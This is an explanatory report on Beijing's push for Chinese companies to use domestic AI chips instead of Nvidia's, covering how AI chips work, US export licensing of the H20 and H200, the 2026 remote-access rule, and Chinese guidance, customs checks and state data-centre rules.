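# China's push to replace Nvidia AI chips with domestic ones

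## What are AI chips, and who sells them in China?

China's government is pressing the country's technology companies to run their artificial intelligence on Chinese chips instead of those from Nvidia, the American company that once supplied nearly all their AI chips. On 7 August, CFi.CN's *中国AI芯片厂商订单暴增 上半年营收有望大涨* (2026) forecast large sales increases at Cambricon, Moore Threads and other Chinese chip designers, and credited Beijing's push for domestic components with the extra orders. A week earlier, Liu's *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (2026) cited market sources who described direct pressure from Beijing on the big AI companies. Yet Nvidia had Washington's permission, announced by Donald Trump in December 2025, to sell China a strong chip, the H200 (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). Chinese buyers were turning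 to domestic suppliers even though, at least on paper, they had a good foreign alternative.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Running the model mostly means multiplying those numbers by others and adding up the products. An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles long, varied sequences of instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip performs many thousands of near-identical multiplications at once. Nvidia's AI chips grew out of graphics processors (GPUs), which did similar arithmetic for the pixels of video games. The trade press still tends to call any AI chip a GPU or an accelerator.

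The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates or improves a model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer one token at a time.

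Training and inference load a chip differently, as a rough calculation shows. A strong chip of the H200's generation in practice performs roughly 400 trillion operations a second and reads roughly 4 trillion bytes a second from its memory. Training a model with 70 billion parameters takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training it on ten trillion tokens of text takes about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take one chip more than 330 years, or ten thousand chips about 12 days if they lost no time coordinating.

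Chips that train a model together in a cluster lose time exchanging data. Each chip handles a share of the work, and the chips must combine their corrections to the model's parameters before each new step. If the links between them are slow, the arithmetic units sit idle while the data travels. A company that trains large models therefore has to judge the network as carefully as the chips.

Inference, by contrast, is limited mainly by memory. To produce one token of an answer, the same model needs about 140 billion operations, which take the chip a third of a millisecond. But the chip also has to read all 70 billion parameters from memory, which takes about 17 milliseconds at one byte per parameter. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle 98% of the time. Operators therefore answer dozens of users together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all. But each conversation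 also takes up some memory, so the size of the memory limits the number of users per chip. Designers address both problems with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver per second.

The value of an AI chip thus depends on its arithmetic speed, memory and links, and how much each matters depends on the job. This gives Chinese designers an opportunity, since a chip with mediocre arithmetic speed and good memory can still be decent for inference. According to CFi.CN, Chinese companies are moving from training models towards everyday use of them, and now care more about total cost than about the peak speed of one chip. The same item describes Chinese suppliers showing clusters of tens of thousands of chips, using larger numbers to compensate for the weakness of each chip.

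Training is the harder task for Chinese chips. In December 2026, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* summarised research by the brokerage Orient Securities, which still regarded training advanced models as a major challenge because individual Chinese chips were slower than Nvidia's. The brokerage said designers were trying to narrow the gap with better memory and links. In 2025, the start-up DeepSeek was training some of its models on Huawei chips but kept Nvidia's for the largest, according to a report by The Information that the Taipei Times (2025) cited.

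### Why software ties buyers to a supplier

A company that owns Nvidia chips can't switch to Huawei's without dealing with differences in software. Programmers usually rely on ready-made routines for common operations, and engineers have to tune each routine to the chip it runs on. Most AI code was written for CUDA, Nvidia's collection of these routines and tools. A rival supplier must offer its own version of every routine that a customer's code uses. If one is missing or slow, the customer's engineers have to write a replacement and check that the results still agree, because small differences in rounding can spoil a training run that lasts for weeks. This engineering work adds to the cost of switching to a cheaper chip.

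Chinese designers have tried several ways around the problem. Moore Threads has its own programming software, MUSA. *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MUSA supports more than 800,000 developers. That figure doesn't show how many of them use MUSA for serious work. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) cites analysts who say other developers are turning to compatibility layers, software that lets existing code run on domestic chips.

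A third approach is to adapt each new model to many chips before its release. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had SenseNova Loop-9B, a model from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, running on their hardware the day it was released, 17 November 2026. Judging by its name, the model has only nine billion parameters, and getting a small finished model to run is far easier than training a large one. In July 2026, *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026) still listed software, along with manufacturing capacity, among the constraints on Huawei's chips.

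### Designers, foundries and memory makers

Most companies that sell AI chips, including Nvidia and Cambricon, design them and pay a foundry to manufacture them. Nvidia's main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, the most advanced in the world. Chinese designers depend largely on SMIC, the leading foundry in mainland China, and compete for its production capacity. In late 2025, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon wanted to more than triple its output. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's N+2 process, which is used to make advanced chips, could hinder that plan.

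A foundry makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and some of them turn out faulty. The share that works is called the yield. If a wafer holds 60 large chips and the yield is 20%, the designer gets 12 working chips for the cost of the whole wafer. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU maker Cambricon's Q1 revenue hits $423 million* mentions reported yields of around 20% on the SMIC process that Cambricon uses. A higher yield would give Cambricon more chips from the same machines.

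The memory comes from other companies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate HBM production, while China's leading memory maker is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). US restrictions also cover HBM, and MERICS, a German institute for research on China, reports that Chinese memory makers are looking into using large quantities of DDR5, a cheaper and slower type of memory, instead. By the arithmetic above, an AI chip with DDR5 could hold a big model but would produce its answers more slowly. Finally, a packaging company joins the processor and memory into one component. Chinese companies have worked hard on packaging because it can recover some of the performance lost by using an older manufacturing process.

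### The sellers

Nvidia makes the AI chips that buyers compare all others against. It designed the H20 for the Chinese market as a weaker chip that complied with US export limits. The much stronger H200 is from Hopper, the generation before Nvidia's current Blackwell chips.

Huawei, a telecommunications company based in Shenzhen, is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. MERICS describes its Ascend chips as the domestic standard. Huawei also builds the servers and clusters that house the chips, so it can sell customers a complete system.

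Cambricon, by contrast, makes little besides AI chips. Two brothers founded the company, which is based in Beijing and partly state-owned (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*). Huawei was once a major customer and is now its chief domestic rival. Nearly all of Cambricon's sales are of chips for cloud data centres. According to Caixin Global, the companies that use them for both training and inference include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which develop language models.

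Hygon sells both AI chips, which it calls deep computing units, and x86 CPUs, the same type as Intel's processors. Much existing business software runs on x86, and according to Caixin Global, cautious customers in telecommunications, finance and government prefer Hygon because of this compatibility.

The former head of Nvidia's business in China founded Moore Threads in 2020 (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs*, 2026). Its GPUs can draw graphics as well as run AI models. When the company gave investors a sales forecast, it also claimed that its main AI chip, the MTT S5000, matches top foreign chips in computing efficiency (Cao, *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges*, 2026).

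Analysts place Moore Threads and the Shanghai companies MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame in a second tier behind Huawei and Cambricon (Liu, 2026, *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*). Former engineers of AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, founded MetaX in 2020. Biren designs general-purpose GPUs for data centres. Iluvatar CoreX sells separate product lines for training and for inference.

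Some internet companies also design chips for themselves. Alibaba does so through its chip unit, T-Head, and the search company Baidu through Kunlun, also known as Kunlunxin. Both, like Huawei, are in what *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026) calls the 10,000-chip club, at least nine Chinese suppliers that had each passed 10,000 units in orders by February 2026. That is a low bar, since the training run worked out above would take 10,000 chips on its own. Still, chips designed inside internet companies make up enough of the market that the research firm TrendForce counts them separately from those of Huawei and Cambricon (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*).

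### The buyers, and what the two governments want

A few large companies do much of the buying. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one of China's largest cloud providers. Two people told Liu in June 2026 that it had recently bought tens of thousands of AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX at a favourable price and was talking to other second-tier designers. ByteDance seems to be even more important to Cambricon. Tom's Hardware reports that one customer brought in roughly 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and that Chinese media identify this customer as ByteDance.

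Alibaba, which runs China's biggest cloud business, buys chips from others and also designs its own through T-Head. *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia's advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026) lists it with Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, among the country's biggest builders of AI infrastructure. DeepSeek is much smaller, but its choice of chips attracts attention because its models are among the best known in China, and other companies can infer from it what domestic hardware is good for. Telecom carriers and independent data centre operators also buy chips, according to Caixin Global's *Rising Revenues Mask Profit Hurdles for China's GPU Quartet* (2026). Still, demand is so concentrated that a government wanting to redirect it needs to persuade only a few companies.

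According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), the US restricts chip sales to keep China from getting AI that could strengthen its military. The Trump administration also wants American chips to compete with Huawei's in China. China wants a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off, and its authorities cite uncertain US export rules when they urge agencies to buy domestic chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese officials also worry that Nvidia's chips could reveal their location or be shut down from abroad, though Nvidia firmly denies this, according to the Gulf Times.

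## What has Washington allowed Nvidia to sell to China?

The US restricts AI chip exports mainly by speed. A company needs an export licence from the Commerce Department to sell a chip above a certain speed to a given foreign buyer. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants these licences, announces in advance how it will treat applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", while applicants have a real chance under "case-by-case review". Between 2022 and 2026, the bureau changed both the speed limits and its treatment of chips above them, sometimes tightening the rules and sometimes loosening them.

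### Speed limits and the chips built to fit them

Under the first US controls, issued on 7 October 2022, a chip needed a licence for sale to China only if it reached both of two limits, as Nvidia's A100 did. The first was an arithmetic score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. (Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by length makes scores for different formats comparable.) US rules now call this score total processing performance, or TPP. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the chip's links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the A100 but slower links, and went on selling to China.

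The bureau closed that gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of links, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself, and set lower limits for chips that do a lot of computation for their size. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), sellers have also needed a licence since November 2023 to sell to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a third country.

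The bureau also put Biren, Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that can't receive American technology without a licence. Foundries need a licence to send chips to these companies, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In practice this largely closed TSMC to Biren and Moore Threads, which helps explain the competition for capacity at SMIC.

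Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 limits. One of the new thresholds was an arithmetic score (TPP) of 2,400, and the H20 scores about 2,370. But the rule set no limit on memory, and the H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, not far below the H200's 4,800. Since inference depends mainly on memory, the H20 was much better at answering users than one would expect from its TPP.

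### The H20 and the price of a licence

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, and that officials had cited the risk of such chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) instead describes the requirement as leverage in that spring's tariff dispute, and says Nvidia's chips then left the Chinese market for a time.

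Washington reversed course within months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licences, and in August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would in return give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. He said he had first asked for 20%. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect. The chip had not changed since April, so its technical danger seems very unlikely to have been the only consideration.

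On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further, announcing that his administration would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026), which publishes law firms' notes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the permission followed a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the 2022 limit.

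### The terms of January 2026

The announcement became regulation on 15 January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Judging by the approximate specifications of some leading chips, the bureau fitted these limits closely to products already on the market.

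| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

An application for a chip within the limits will be considered, but not necessarily approved. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, so Nvidia can't design a new one just to fit the limits on sales to China, as it did with the H20. The seller must also certify a long list of other points, and the bureau presumes denial if the certification is missing.

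For each product, the computing power a maker exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States between the product's launch and the date of the application. The rule's introduction states the cap as 50% of shipments, while the binding text measures it in total processing performance (TPP), but the two are equivalent for a single product. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau, and further American sales would raise that limit.

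The seller must also show that exports to China won't delay any order in the United States for its advanced chips, old or new, and won't take up foundry capacity that could make equally or more advanced chips for Americans. Taken strictly, the second condition is hard to meet for the H200, because TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a version of the same process. A seller could meet it more easily with chips already in stock.

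The remaining conditions concern the Chinese buyer. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, or to anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it checks its customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must give the bureau a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

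Another clause bars those customers from transferring the parameters of a model they trained on the licensed chips to any user the licence doesn't name, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a company that trained a model on rented H200s from publishing it for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does with its models.

Most of these promises would be difficult to check from Washington. The bureau reserves the right to verify them by any method it thinks appropriate, but the only check the rule assigns to an outsider is a laboratory test of the chips before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. It may pick a sample from each batch to test. The test can confirm that a chip is no faster than the licence allows, but it cannot show who uses the chip afterwards.

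In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), its head, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, argued that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The bureau expected the policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### Why chips made in Taiwan went through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule required sellers to send the chips to the United States before exporting them to China. Only exports from the United States qualify for the more lenient review, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The bureau still presumes denial if the seller ships the same chip to China from anywhere else. The laboratory test must also take place in the United States.

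Routing the chips through the United States gave the government a way to collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had raised questions about the H20 arrangement and its 15% share of revenue. A tariff on imports avoids this problem, at least formally. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised its chip tariffs alongside the licensing change and used the same performance thresholds. AsiaOne reports that the tariff applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The importer would pay $5,000 on a chip with a customs value of $20,000.

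A licensed H200 thus went from Taiwan to the United States, where Nvidia paid the tariff, waited for the laboratory's certificate and filed it with the bureau. The chip could leave for China only after these steps, and Chinese authorities still had to approve its entry.

### Licences granted and chips delivered

In May 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that none had received any yet. Its sources said the companies included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By July the department had also cleared a unit of the telecommunications equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms to buy Nvidia and AMD chips.

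Under Secretary Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that shipments of the H200 had begun, but that there had been "minimal exports" and "very few" chips. This was the first official account of deliveries. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the account covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse counts as an export even if no Chinese company can use it yet.

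The public learned how much Washington had approved by then only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the licence records (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 to May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which leaves about 607,000 for other buyers.

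These numbers are much larger than outsiders had thought. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, and Tencent's approvals total 50% more than that. If the volume cap applied to all 879,000 chips, Nvidia and AMD would have to ship at least 1.76 million of the same products to American customers before exporting the last one.

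The records show only what Washington permitted. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In August 2026, when Chinese chip designers were expecting a surge in their own sales, the H200 was "recently cleared" in the sense that Washington had issued licences. As of July, almost none of the chips had arrived.

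Slow licensing can't explain much of that gap, given how many chips the department had approved by the end of May. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The testing and the trip through the United States may have held back some shipments, but Beijing was also restricting imports.

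Members of both parties thought the department too lenient. All four buyers that the House committee highlighted are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Being on that list doesn't by itself make a company a military user under the export rules, so the approvals didn't necessarily break the January conditions. They do show how narrowly the department read those conditions. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department had added no Chinese company to an export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that officials were holding off on adding more than 100 candidate companies to the Entity List, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

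### Renting chips abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an Nvidia chip could often rent one in another country. The chip stayed in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, while the customer sent it data and received the results over the internet. This was generally legal because the bureau had said in a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

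The 2023 rules required a licence for Chinese companies' foreign units to obtain the chips. It became unclear whether this requirement still applied after May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. AsiaOne reported that some foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have obtained Blackwell chips in the meantime. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated in guidance that the older requirement had never lapsed. Bill Huizenga, a Republican member of the House committee, asked Kessler why the guidance let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through loopholes or smuggling. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves.

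The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed rented chips on 16 November 2026, when it filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau reviews applications case by case. It described the rule as an extension of the existing limits on physical sales, since a Chinese company can train a model with military uses on rented chips as well as on its own.

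"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Under the earlier assumptions for a 70-billion-parameter model, that many chips would take more than five months to complete a training run that 10,000 chips could finish in 12 days. Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips for modest work without a licence, but training a large model that way would be slow.

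An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster explain that the count includes linked data centres that share work and data as a single system. A change of use can also trigger the licence requirement. For example, an operator that bought chips for European customers needs a licence when it later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

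The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. This seems to let a company such as ByteDance keep using rented American chips to select videos, but the exemption doesn't cover training a large language model on them.

The rule also covers chips that might be diverted to China on the way to another country. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporters file reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but the limit on serving Chinese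 customers applies there as it does everywhere else.

The third part affects chip designers. When a company that the US hasn't approved asks a foreign foundry for an advanced processor, the US presumes that the product is a restricted AI chip for data centres unless the foundry or packaging company shows otherwise. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. That makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have its chips made outside China, including through a company in Singapore or Malaysia.

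The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. This suggests that by November others in the administration wanted a harder line than the department that had been approving H200s.

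The rule took effect on 19 November and also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule. It left the January terms for the H200 in place, although Nvidia had just told investors that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of that generation to China. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule is interim and could still change, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked sites. It also thinks some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

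## How does Beijing steer companies away from Nvidia?

Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips since 2024, mostly through private instructions, or "guidance", that usually have no published text. Much of what outsiders know about these instructions therefore comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. In 2025 the most active agency was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. In 2026 customs and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, became more important because they control whether Nvidia's H200 chips can enter the mainland.

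| Date | Measure | Issuer | Whom it bound | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Guidance against buying the H20 | Unnamed regulators | AI companies | Press reports |
| July 2025 | Questioning over alleged flaws in the H20 | CAC | Nvidia | Official notice |
| September 2025 | Antitrust finding | Antitrust authority | Nvidia | Official announcement |
| September 2025 | Order to stop testing and buying the RTX Pro 6000D | CAC | Large technology companies | Unnamed sources |
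| Autumn 2025 | Stricter checks at ports | Customs, with the CAC | Importers | Unnamed sources |
| Late 2025 | Only domestic AI chips in new state-funded data centres | Unknown | Projects with state money | Unnamed sources |
| Late 2025 | Cheaper electricity for users of domestic chips | Local governments | Nobody (an incentive) | Press reports |
| From January 2026 | Import approval for the H200 | Customs and NDRC | Importers and buyers | Unnamed sources |
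| June 2026 (draft) | Data-centre plan with at least 80% domestic technology | NDRC and other agencies | Mainly state telecom carriers | Unnamed sources |

### From advice to orders

The first step was mild. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that regulators had issued guidance steering AI companies away from the H20, then the strongest chip Nvidia could legally sell them. *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar after Beijing urges AI* (Meyer, 2024) reported that shares in Cambricon and SMIC rose by 20% the following Monday, the most the Shanghai exchange allows in a day.

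Beijing's pressure seems to have had limited effect on Chinese buyers. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s to China in the quarter that ended in April 2025, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*. Some buyers may have been stockpiling in case Washington cut them off, which the Taipei Times suggested as a reason for the H20's 2024 sales. Buyers also had trouble getting enough domestic chips. Meyer cites a Reuters source who said in September 2024 that Huawei was delivering its Ascend 910B too slowly for ByteDance.

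On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that Washington would license the H20 again, the CAC summoned the company over "backdoor safety risks". The regulator was concerned that someone could use a backdoor, a hidden way into a device, to track H20s or turn them off remotely. Fortune (2025) reported that the CAC announced the meeting on its website and demanded an explanation and supporting documents from Nvidia.

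China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, described the summons as a way to protect Chinese users' data. It also mentioned that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Those proposals gave Beijing a reason to question Nvidia, but they don't show that the H20 already had such functions.

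Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors and give no one remote access or control. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is typically not an administrative penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia's summons required it to answer questions but did not formally bar Chinese companies from buying the chip.

Within weeks, authorities sent letters to leading technology companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for sensitive government work, according to Briefly's *Beijing demands Chinese tech terminate Nvidia orders*. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story, says this effectively blocked H20 sales from about August 2025.

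In mid-September the CAC went further and told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to end their testing and orders of the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. According to *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw, 2025), several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers, but told those suppliers to stop after hearing from the CAC.

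The Standard's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, FT reports* calls this order stronger than the earlier H20 guidance, but the chip it covered was also easier to give up. According to Briefly, that chip roughly matches the H20 in high-precision arithmetic speed but has less than half the memory bandwidth and no high-speed links between chips. This made it poorly suited to training large models, and its slow memory limited its use for inference.

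Accounts of the order's scope differ. The Financial Times first reported that it covered all of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). In October the newspaper again described the order as covering all Nvidia products. In *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), Bloomberg's own sources mentioned only the RTX Pro 6000D and said the decision wasn't public.

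Beijing's order seems more likely to have covered specific Nvidia chips than all of them. In September 2025 the difference hardly mattered, because the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D were the main AI chips Nvidia could legally offer Chinese data centres. It began to matter in December, when Trump offered China the H200. An order against all Nvidia chips would already have covered the H200, yet officials treated it as a new question.

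In September 2025, a few days before news of the RTX Pro 6000D order broke, Chinese officials announced that Nvidia had violated the country's antitrust law. In 2020, China had approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on certain conditions, and officials found that Nvidia hadn't complied with them (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges as Beijing tries to push homegrown*). The finding put pressure on Nvidia but didn't stop anyone from buying its chips. Gordon adds that China has used antitrust investigations before to show displeasure with US trade policy.

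Customs checks gave the guidance more force. Officers had previously done little to stop chip imports as long as the importer paid the duties. In the autumn of 2025, teams at major ports began strict checks on semiconductor shipments in coordination with the CAC, three people told the Financial Times. They started with the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure companies had stopped ordering them. One person said the checks later extended to all advanced chips, including those smuggled in violation of US rules. Some officers also looked for false declarations on past imports.

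### Controlling what state money buys

The strictest known rule applies to data centres built with public money. In November 2025 two sources told Reuters that new data-centre projects with any state funding had to use only domestic AI chips. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025) reports that owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Authorities would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

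The rule could affect a large part of the market. Most Chinese data centres have received some state funding, and AI data-centre projects have drawn more than $100 billion of it since 2021, according to Reuters' review of government tenders. The rule can also apply to private companies. One source said a private developer in a northwestern province had planned to use Nvidia chips in a facility with state funding, but the project stopped before construction began.

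Reuters' sources didn't say which body was behind the rule and didn't know whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the rule as in force with no revocation date, but the entry describes a reported ban and dates from the day the news appeared, so it isn't independent evidence that officials were still applying the rule a year later.

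Local governments also tried to make domestic chips cheaper to run. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu and Guizhou were offering some large data centres subsidies that cut their electricity bills by up to half, provided they used domestic chips. Chinese chips tend to need more electricity for the same work. If a domestic chip needs 40% more than an Nvidia chip but its operator pays half price for electricity, its bill is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7 times the Nvidia chip's full-price bill, or 30% lower. The subsidy doesn't reduce the work of adapting software to domestic chips.

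The largest potential source of state demand is a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, a June 2026 Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore, reports that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres, and the government wants to connect facilities into one network by 2028. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state investment funds, with some bank loans and private capital. Adding work on the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan.

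At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers. Bloomberg didn't specify whether this share is measured in units, money or computing power. It's also unclear how the figure relates to the rule on state-funded data centres. If that rule applied strictly and nationwide, all the AI chips would have to be domestic, and any foreign technology would have to be other equipment. The 80% figure could also mean that planners expect to allow some foreign AI chips.

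The plan was still in early discussion in June, and Bloomberg's sources warned that details could change. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected the same amount, about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years, in January 2025, when the NDRC and two other agencies published guidelines for national data infrastructure. But the two figures may cover different spending. The 2025 projection was for the total investment that building the infrastructure would encourage, while Bloomberg's sources described mostly public funds and excluded spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

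Trivium calls the sum, about $60 billion a year, "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion it expects the largest US cloud companies to invest in 2026. It would still be a lot for Chinese chip designers. They would receive about 160 billion yuan a year from this programme if half of the money went on AI chips and the 80% applied to spending, though both assumptions are only illustrative.

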